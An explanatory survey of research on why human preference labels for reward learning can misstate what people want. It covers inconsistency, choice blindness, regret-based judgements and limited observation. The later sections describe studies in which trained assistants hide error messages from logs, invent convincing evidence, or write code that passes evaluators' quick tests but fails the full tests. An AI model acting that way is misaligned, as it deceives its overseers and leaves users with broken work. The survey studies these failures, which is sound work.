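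| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Real views that may not be firm yet | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

These percentages describe what the researchers judged to be the causes of inconsistency. They don't show how common inconsistency is, because every case was selected for having different scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical items received similar scores. Greetings and other stock phrases are also more likely than long answers to recur word for word. They account for 18 of the 44 cases, and the researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores.

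The scores may also depend on the other replies on the screen. Participants saw up to four replies to an opening message and two replies to each later one, so the same greeting might deserve 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones. The two replies to each later message came from the same model and could occasionally be identical. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeats as separate occasions but don't say how they treated identical replies on one screen.

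A person's scores can change while their choices stay the same. If a participant feels generous and adds 30 points to every reply's score, the order doesn't change, and a preference query records only the order. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a scale is more mentally demanding than ranking and adds some noise to each person's answers. But comparisons aren't necessarily more trustworthy, since some people choose one gamble yet put a higher price on the other, so the two methods give opposite preferences.

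### Harm ratings that depend on wording

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar ones and judged three pairs equivalent apart from wording. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the ratings of these three pairs. One participant gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

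Scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts, 22% for two questions about analysing software for security weaknesses, and 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. The two security questions had almost equal average scores, 48 and 49, so the large differences mostly cancelled out, as random error would. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, which looks like a systematic effect of wording, unless participants saw a real difference between the requests. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more reckless than the other version's wording.

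In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to be rated more harmful. Participants rated the prompts in the opposite order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes, but the opposite order can be reasonable. In one pair about self-injury, they expected a lower score for the prompt whose writer claims to want to avoid the risks. A suspicious reader might think the claim was an excuse and give that prompt a higher score.

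### How many harm verdicts change?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these annotators, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. They counted a person as consistent if their scores varied much less within a theme than in random groups of prompts of the same size.

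Annotators with below-average ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was -0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency makes harm judgements more lenient. If so, averaging the scores would not remove its effect.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether people would give the same answer again. Suppose one annotator gives every privacy prompt a score of 90, while another gives mild ones 20 and serious ones 90. The first counts as perfectly consistent because their scores don't vary within the theme. The second counts as much less consistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly. Removing people with high ratios may remove those who judge each prompt on its details and keep those who react to the topic. This could also explain why the remaining scores are higher.

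The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce. In the detailed results, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7% of 150, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their figure.

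Some verdicts would likely change whichever annotators one removes, because small shifts in the average can change the verdict on borderline prompts. Li and colleagues chose many such prompts, aiming for 64% of their set to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed half of the annotators at random, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from inconsistency. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

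### Choices that people don't remember making

Another way to test whether people know their own preferences is to tell them they chose something else. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose between pictures of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

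In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference queries. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On some trials, the next page showed only the chosen reply and asked the annotator to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In 182 of these 200 swaps (91%), the annotator's explanation didn't say that the reply was the wrong one, and 39 of the 50 annotators didn't object to any of their four swaps.

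In one case, an annotator chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The reply swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the annotator praised this second reply as specific and accurate.

The explanations suggest that many annotators remembered more than the 91% figure implies. Language models sorted the explanations, and people then checked the sorting by hand.

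| What the explanation referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator said that the reply was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

So in more than a third of cases, annotators were still defending their original choice. They counted as noticing the swap only if they said so explicitly, so criticizing the displayed reply didn't count. Across the experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation afterwards although they hadn't reported any swap when it happened. Some may have suspected a technical fault and decided not to mention it.

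Failing to notice a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. An annotator can compare two unfamiliar texts carefully, pick the one that better serves their objective, and forget which it was a few seconds later. The original choice came before the swap, so the swap could not have affected it, and ordinary annotation platforms record that choice unchanged. To test whether it reflected a stable preference, Wu would have had to ask annotators to choose between the same two texts again, which he lists as future work.

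Earlier experiments that measured people's subsequent choices offer better evidence that people construct preferences. In studies Wu cites, participants who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. If a false report of a choice can change later preferences, the original preferences were probably not firmly settled. Wu's experiment doesn't show whether this also happens with chatbot replies. Separately, Wu corrupts preference labels to measure the effect on reward models, but the corruption rates he uses are not estimates of how often people choose wrongly.

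### Asking again after three days

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses the question more directly. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own chatbot history. Only one reply in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
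|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These are real preference queries about the participants' own questions, and participants failed to repeat even "much better" answers about a quarter of the time. They had not necessarily reversed their preference, because they could also say that the replies were about the same. The sample is also very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a difference as large as the one between 58.6% and 73.9% would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

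Stronger preferences should be more stable under the Bradley-Terry model, and the retest gives some support for this. The result also suggests that reducing "slightly better" and "much better" to the same label, a common practice Lambert described, discards information about how stable an answer is. The retest researchers dealt with the problem by evaluating their reward models only on pairs with a "much better" answer.

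A 68% repeat rate can have very different causes. Leaving ties aside, suppose a person has a weak preference on every pair and picks the reply they prefer 80% of the time. They give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose instead that they have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and pick at random on the rest. They then repeat their answer on all the pairs where their preference is firm and on half of the others, so the repeat rate is again 36% + 32% = 68%.

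Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two people, since each would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. With ten askings, the person with many weak preferences would give the same answer every time on about 11% of pairs, while the person with firm preferences on some pairs and none on the rest would do so on 36%. Short retests can therefore show that answers are unstable, but they can't show which of these two patterns a person has.

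### When there is nothing to misstate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes have no preference between two options, and that this is not just a gap in our knowledge. Its example is someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good, which the paper calls a preferential gap.

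A preferential gap differs from a tie. If two options were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra $100 a month after moving, would settle the choice. Someone torn between freedom and security may still be undecided after that improvement. An ordinary reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a single number. Either one number is already larger, or the two are equal and any increase breaks the tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the alternative of giving each option a range of values. One option could then count as better only if its whole range were above the other's, so a small improvement would often leave the ranges overlapping and neither option better.

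They also explain how people with stable values can give unstable answers. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Suppose an annotator compares a long reply, which scores 8 for thoroughness and 2 for brevity, with a short one, which scores 3 and 9. If the weight on thoroughness is w and the weight on brevity is 1 − w, the long reply is worth 2 + 6w and the short one 9 − 6w, so the long reply wins when w is above about 0.58. If w varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 from day to day, the annotator picks the long reply 54% of the time. The answers look almost random, but each one follows from the same scores and the weight that seemed right that day.

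On this account, an annotator who picks the long reply on Monday and the short one on Tuesday may not have made a mistake on either day, and it would be wrong to assume that one fixed reward explains both answers.

One reply is that a stable tendency to choose A is itself a weak preference. Whether that is right depends on what "preference" means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a disposition to choose something, a feeling of liking it more, and a considered judgement that it is better overall. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a preference in the first sense, but might still say on reflection that neither option is better. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that choosing A in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable, as long as the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations. They object to treating answers the same way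 when they are random or depend on wording or order.

Truly random answers are a less serious problem for reward learning than answers that depend on circumstances. If a person doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses, their answers will split evenly, and with enough data the learner will give both greetings the same reward. That result is reasonable, although collecting the answers uses up part of the annotation budget. But suppose an annotator always prefers the long reply when they have time to read it and chooses at random when they are in a hurry. If half of the queries arrive in each situation, they pick the long reply 75% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 infers a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. The inferred difference would be zero if they were always in a hurry, and would grow without limit if they never were.

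The 75% therefore depends on both the annotator and the conditions under which they answered, and it is a good guide to what the chatbot's users will want only if those users are in a hurry as often as the annotator was. The chatbot can also influence people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through interacting with AI systems, and that a measure based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that changes what they want.

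## What do people take the question to be asking?

An annotator who knows what they want must still decide what "which is better?" means. If the options are two short clips of a robot, the question could be about what the robot achieved during the clip, where it ended up, or how well it chose its actions. Even if the annotator answers one of these questions correctly, a learner that assumes they were answering another may infer the wrong reward.

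### Three readings of the same question

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes and its goal is five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away.

The simplest way to compare the clips is to add up the rewards in each, which gives the partial return:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Both clips have a partial return of −2. Most reward learners put partial returns into the Bradley-Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues did, and the model then predicts that annotators will split evenly between the clips. But most people would probably choose the robot that is getting closer.

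One reason is that they consider where the robot ends up. Let V(s) be the total reward the robot can expect from position s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Then

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start).

V is −5 at the start, −3 after two steps towards the goal and −7 after two steps away. The change is therefore −2 − 3 + 5 = 0 for the first clip and −2 − 7 + 5 = −4 for the second.

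Annotators might also judge the decisions themselves. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in position s and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a clip measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum over all steps of V(s) − Q(s, a).

A step towards the goal has no regret, because the robot could not have done better. A step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The regrets of the two clips are 0 and 4, and if annotators compare regrets with β = 1,

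P(towards preferred to away) = 1/(1 + exp(−(4 − 0))) ≈ 0.98.

When the outcome of every action is certain, the change in expected return is regret with a minus sign, so the two lead to the same answers. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
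|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An annotator who judges by outcomes will almost always prefer the winning ticket to no ticket. One who judges by regret, with β = 1, will choose the winning ticket only 29% of the time, because buying it was a bad decision even though it won.

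Partial return and regret lead to the same answers if two clips start in the same place, involve no luck and run until the task is over. The answers can differ when a clip stops partway. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. This clip has a higher partial return than one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape, because the scrape lowers the return and the crash hasn't happened yet.

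### How people judged a delivery van

In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested which reading fits people's answers. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move lowers the score by 1 on ordinary road and by 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game.

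Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the game and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each reading's prediction for every pair. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the participant's answer, so regret had a real but modest advantage. Neither reading could do well on pairs that a participant called equal, because the loss on each tie is at least 0.69 whatever the prediction.

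Other evidence shows more directly that people did not judge a clip only by its rewards. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects.

The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so their results may exaggerate the difference between the two for ordinary clips. Later experiments partly address this concern. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), two groups without special instructions judged clips made up mostly of random moves. Regret correctly predicted 69% and 70% of their answers, while partial return predicted 54% and 55%.

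Knox and colleagues also compared the driving policies learned under each assumption. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret assumption produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always produced near-optimal policies, although those based on regret usually scored slightly higher.

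This suggests that enough data can make up for the wrong reading, but the researchers collected 375 of the 1,812 answers in a second round solely to improve the results for partial return. Without those answers, the policies based on partial return did worse than random driving. The extra pairs included clips in which the van finished early, which help determine the zero point of the reward scale.

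### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues argue that regret would be the better choice even if people could be persuaded to follow either reading perfectly. They prove that unlimited regret-based answers about every possible pair of clips identify the best policies, whether or not the answers contain random errors. A clip has zero regret if it contains only optimal decisions and more than zero otherwise, so the top-ranked clips are exactly the optimal ones. Together, these clips show the best actions in every situation.

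Error-free answers based on partial return may lack this information, as in the earlier example of the risky prize. This can also happen when no luck is involved. Suppose a robot can leave a room through a door, with a penalty of 10, or take a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 4, and the door is better if each step has a penalty of 6. An annotator who compares the rewards of single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because one step of the detour has a smaller penalty than the door. An annotator who compares regrets gives different answers, because the door has a regret of 2 when the penalty per step is 4, and starting the detour has a regret of 2 when the penalty per step is 6.

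Single-step comparisons also can't reveal the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives, because a single step contains no later rewards to discount. The discount factor matters because it can change which policy is best. But regret depends on it even for a single step, because V and Q include later rewards.

These results depend on the assumption that annotators can recognise the best decisions, which they often can't. Knox and colleagues designed their game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. Regret still predicted the answers better. They also simulated annotators on 100 random versions of the game, who followed whichever reading the learner assumed. Learning with regret produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size.

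### When the learner mistakes regret for reward

Most reward learners assume that people judge by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show what these learners learn when people judge by regret instead. The learner chooses a number for each step so that the totals explain the answers. If the answers follow regret, the numbers that fit are the negatives of the steps' regrets, a quantity called the optimal advantage. In the walking example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward for each is −1.

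This mistake is often harmless. The best action in any position has an optimal advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative values, so a system that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. Training can even be faster, because the number for each step already reflects its long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues confirmed this speed-up in simulations of 100 small tasks.

The problem is again the arbitrary zero point. If the learner adds 1.5 to every step's number, a step towards the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. The robot gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, so it gets more points by pacing forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting a constant instead can make a system end a task it should continue.

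In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned numbers. One treated them as rewards and maximised their total, and the other took the action with the highest number at each step. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the direction this explanation predicts.

A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. This brought the learned numbers for the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task still often appears.

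Mistaking regret for reward can also lead the robot to choose worse routes when the environment changes. If someone opens a shortcut behind the robot, walking away from the goal may become the quickest way to reach it. The learned reward still penalises those steps, while the true reward of −1 per step would lead the robot to the shortcut.

How annotators interpret the question affects whether the usual method of training chatbots makes sense. Developers often train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply alone. If annotators judge only what a reply achieves immediately, this method ignores the rest of the conversation. If they judge by regret, the score already reflects what the reply makes possible later, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy.

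Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and it asks what jewellery the recipient usually wears. This reply gives no advice, but it may be the best next step. An annotator who judges by immediate results may mark it down, while one who judges by regret may prefer it. Knox and colleagues show that the training calculations are the same in both cases. Their evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery game, so it doesn't show how annotators judge chatbot replies.

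### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen response model instead of looking for a model that fits people better. They tested three interventions, mostly in the delivery game.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it, but nobody told them to use it. Showing these values requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment tests how far people's answers can move and is not a practical method.

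In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised on pairs with feedback. The instructions also told them what to ignore. Participants trained on partial return, for example, were told to ignore whether a path might lead to a higher score later.

The third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to use partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to use regret.

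The table shows how often people's answers matched the reading that the researchers were aiming for.

| Intervention | People per group | Intended reading | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
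| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, game with luck | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, game with luck | 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

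Showing the figures had a large effect, but about a quarter of answers still contradicted them. Training had a similar effect for partial return and a smaller one for regret. The trained groups also answered a reworded question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the results don't isolate the effect of the lessons.

Training on regret didn't carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants trained on regret did find it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They were also less confident that they could calculate the quantity they had learned, which may better explain the result. The researchers add that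 people already tended to follow regret in the new game without training, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question clearly moved people towards partial return but not towards regret. In the game with luck, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider the change in expected return. This wording had no clear effect on how well the answers fitted that reading, but it made them fit regret significantly better. So a question written to encourage one reading can lead people to a different one.

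The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated hundreds of answers from nine or ten people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In the first training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the untrained and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret lessons may therefore have taught people the game better, as well as a way to judge it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that if an intervention had only improved people's understanding of the rewards, their answers should have fitted both readings better than the other groups' answers did, and that this did not happen.

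Answers that fit the assumed reading better didn't always produce a better policy. Training people on partial return made their answers fit it more closely, but the policies learned from those answers were still poor, probably because too few clips ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that included early endings improved the policies. In the spaceship game, training people on regret led to better policies even though their answers fit regret no better than before. The researchers judged these improvements from graphs, without a statistical test.

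### Correcting answers or training people to fit the algorithm?

One defence of these interventions is that they make sure annotators are answering the question that the learning algorithm assumes. Survey designers who ask about income should specify whether they mean before or after tax, and designers of preference queries could likewise specify whether they are asking about immediate results or good decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aim to change how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself.

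But people didn't always agree with what they were taught. After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule for choosing the better path, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. When someone follows the partial-return rule while disagreeing with it, their answers fit the response model better but reflect their own judgement less accurately.

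This need not be a problem if the learner interprets the answers using the rule the person followed. It could then calculate which paths are better in the long run from accurate reports of immediate reward. But the answers from people trained on partial return didn't contain enough information for this.

Except in experiments where researchers assign the rewards, a better fit to the response model is weak evidence that a method has captured what people want. If annotators followed a rule to always pick the shorter reply, their answers would be perfectly predictable but would reveal nothing about what they want.

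Rewording a question to match what the learner assumes is therefore a reasonable correction, if people understand the new wording as intended. Training people to set aside their own judgement is harder to justify without independent evidence that the resulting policy serves them. Training them to answer by regret is easier to justify, because people mostly agreed with the rule and the resulting policies improved.

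Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking about both outcomes and decisions. A person can say that winning the lottery is better than losing it and also that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner can use both answers if it is given the question behind each one.

### "Helpful" and other words that people interpret

Chatbot annotators often have to judge which reply is more helpful, harmless or honest. A 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues found that annotators have considerable freedom in interpreting such principles and often disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from this and other work that collecting preferences is a form of survey design.

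An unusual interpretation of the question leads to a misstatement only if it makes the annotator judge by something other than what she wants. Suppose an annotator wants short replies from a chatbot but takes "more helpful" to mean "containing more useful information". As in the earlier necklace example, the short reply is worth 5 to her and the long one 4. She rates the short reply 3 for information and the long one 8. If she answers with β = 1, she calls the long reply more helpful 99% of the time.

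Asking her again won't expose this systematic error, because she interprets the word the same way each time. The learner would infer that the long reply is better by 5 points, when the short one is better by 1, and would treat her consistency as evidence of a strong preference.

Comparing her answers with other annotators' may not help either, since they may share her interpretation or just seem to have different tastes. The researchers would learn more by asking her a different question about the same two replies. If they asked which reply she would rather receive, and she answered according to her own objective, she would choose the short one 73% of the time.

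## What if people cannot see or foresee what matters?

An annotator can know what she wants, understand the question and still pick the worse option because she is wrong about the facts. For example, if an AI assistant has installed software on her computer, she usually judges its work from a short log and guesses the rest. Her answer is sincere, but it is based on what she thinks happened, which may be wrong.

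### Judging from a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this situation into a response model. The annotator sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each course of events s that could lie behind it. If G(s) is the total true reward of those events, she values the log at

value(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o)·G(s).

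Her answers then follow the Bradley-Terry model with these values in place of the true totals. Her belief may or may not be sensible. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't follow this rule, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

In their main example, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. The annotator knows all these values. When the log mentions only the drivers, she thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure.

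| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log shows | True total | Annotator's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeded | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Assistant stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installation failed openly | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installation failed and the assistant hid it | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

The annotator assigns a value of −2, halfway between 1 and −5, to the log that mentions only the drivers. With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the open one 88% of the time, but if she knew what had happened, she would prefer the open failure 73% of the time.

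If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that reports errors earns (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points on average, while one that suppresses them earns (11 − 5)/2 = 3. But the learned reward for suppressing errors is (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training favours suppressing them. It would favour reporting them only if the annotator were more than five-sixths sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

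Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the annotator than the truly best policy does and makes her overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

### Why suspicion doesn't solve the problem

A suspicious annotator creates a different problem. Suppose the chance of successfully installing CUDA falls to 10%, so the assistant does best to stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point. An annotator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. She correctly values an open attempt at the installation at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so she prefers it to stopping. The assistant trained on her preferences therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, and loses 3.5 points on average compared with stopping.

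This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward while reducing how much the annotator underestimates its work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Both failures can arise in the same task. In a second example, the assistant may install NumPy, a Python library, with a command that prints nothing when it succeeds. If the annotator doubts that no output means success, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. If she too readily takes no output as a sign of success, the assistant learns to skip the installation and let her assume it worked.

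Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observation. A policy that is best by the learned reward but not by the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that the learned reward ranks lower.

### What unlimited answers reveal about hidden events

The standard learner assumes that the annotator saw everything, so collecting more answers doesn't correct its error. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers the value she assigns to each log, up to a constant, and treats that as the value of the events behind the log. In the CUDA example, it values a hidden failure at −2 when the true total is −5.

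A learner given the annotator's beliefs can do better. It searches for totals that, when averaged over what she thinks might have happened, explain her answers. In the NumPy example, this determines the true totals up to a constant.

Knowing the annotator's beliefs isn't enough in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer from her answers only that their totals average 11. Both totals could be 11, but an ordinary success could also be worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed 21. A learner that settled on the second pair would reward concealment even if it had a perfect model of her beliefs.

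Lang and colleagues tried both learners on simulated annotators in four versions of these examples. The standard learner missed the best policy in all four, while the learner that knew the annotator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the answers in that case also fitted other rewards. They also prove that a small mistake about the annotator's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned totals, provided that the answers determine those totals. It is harder to find out what a real person believes about everything she can't see. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only her expectations about the features that affect reward.

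### Do annotators approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

People can also miss facts that are in front of them if they don't have time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. In the first task, evaluators had three minutes to choose the right one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). To help them, they were shown a language model's answer and its argument. In the second task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the second, and paid more for correct judgements.

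For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong, and how often they accepted an incorrect output.

| Task and source of the reward | Errors before RLHF | Errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
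| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more accurate. On the reading task, people who read arguments from the first trained model were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model often wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the handful that evaluators wrote.

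These results are no longer good evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general point that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

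The bugs concern how the models came to produce their outputs, so the error rates may still describe how well people judged those particular outputs in a few minutes. That is relevant to anyone who collects labels under time pressure. The experiments can't establish how much standard training would raise those rates. Even without the bugs, the programming result would be less direct evidence, because the reward came from two simple automatic tests rather than human answers. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate how people checked programs in a pilot study. The models have seven billion parameters each and are far smaller and older than current chatbots.

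*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between approval and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). But these four measures describe the model's writing and don't show how often readers came to believe something false.

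### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An annotator who watches every moment of a clip can still be wrong about what comes next. The regret model assumes that people judge each action as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace perfection with whatever the annotator expects. Let V_b(s) be the total reward she thinks the agent will collect from situation s, and Q_b(s, a) the total she expects if it takes action a first. A clip's score is

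score = sum over all steps of γᵗ·(Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)),

where t counts the steps and γ is the discount factor. The chance of preferring one clip to another is again a logistic function of the difference in scores. If the annotator expects perfect behaviour, this is the regret model with discounting.

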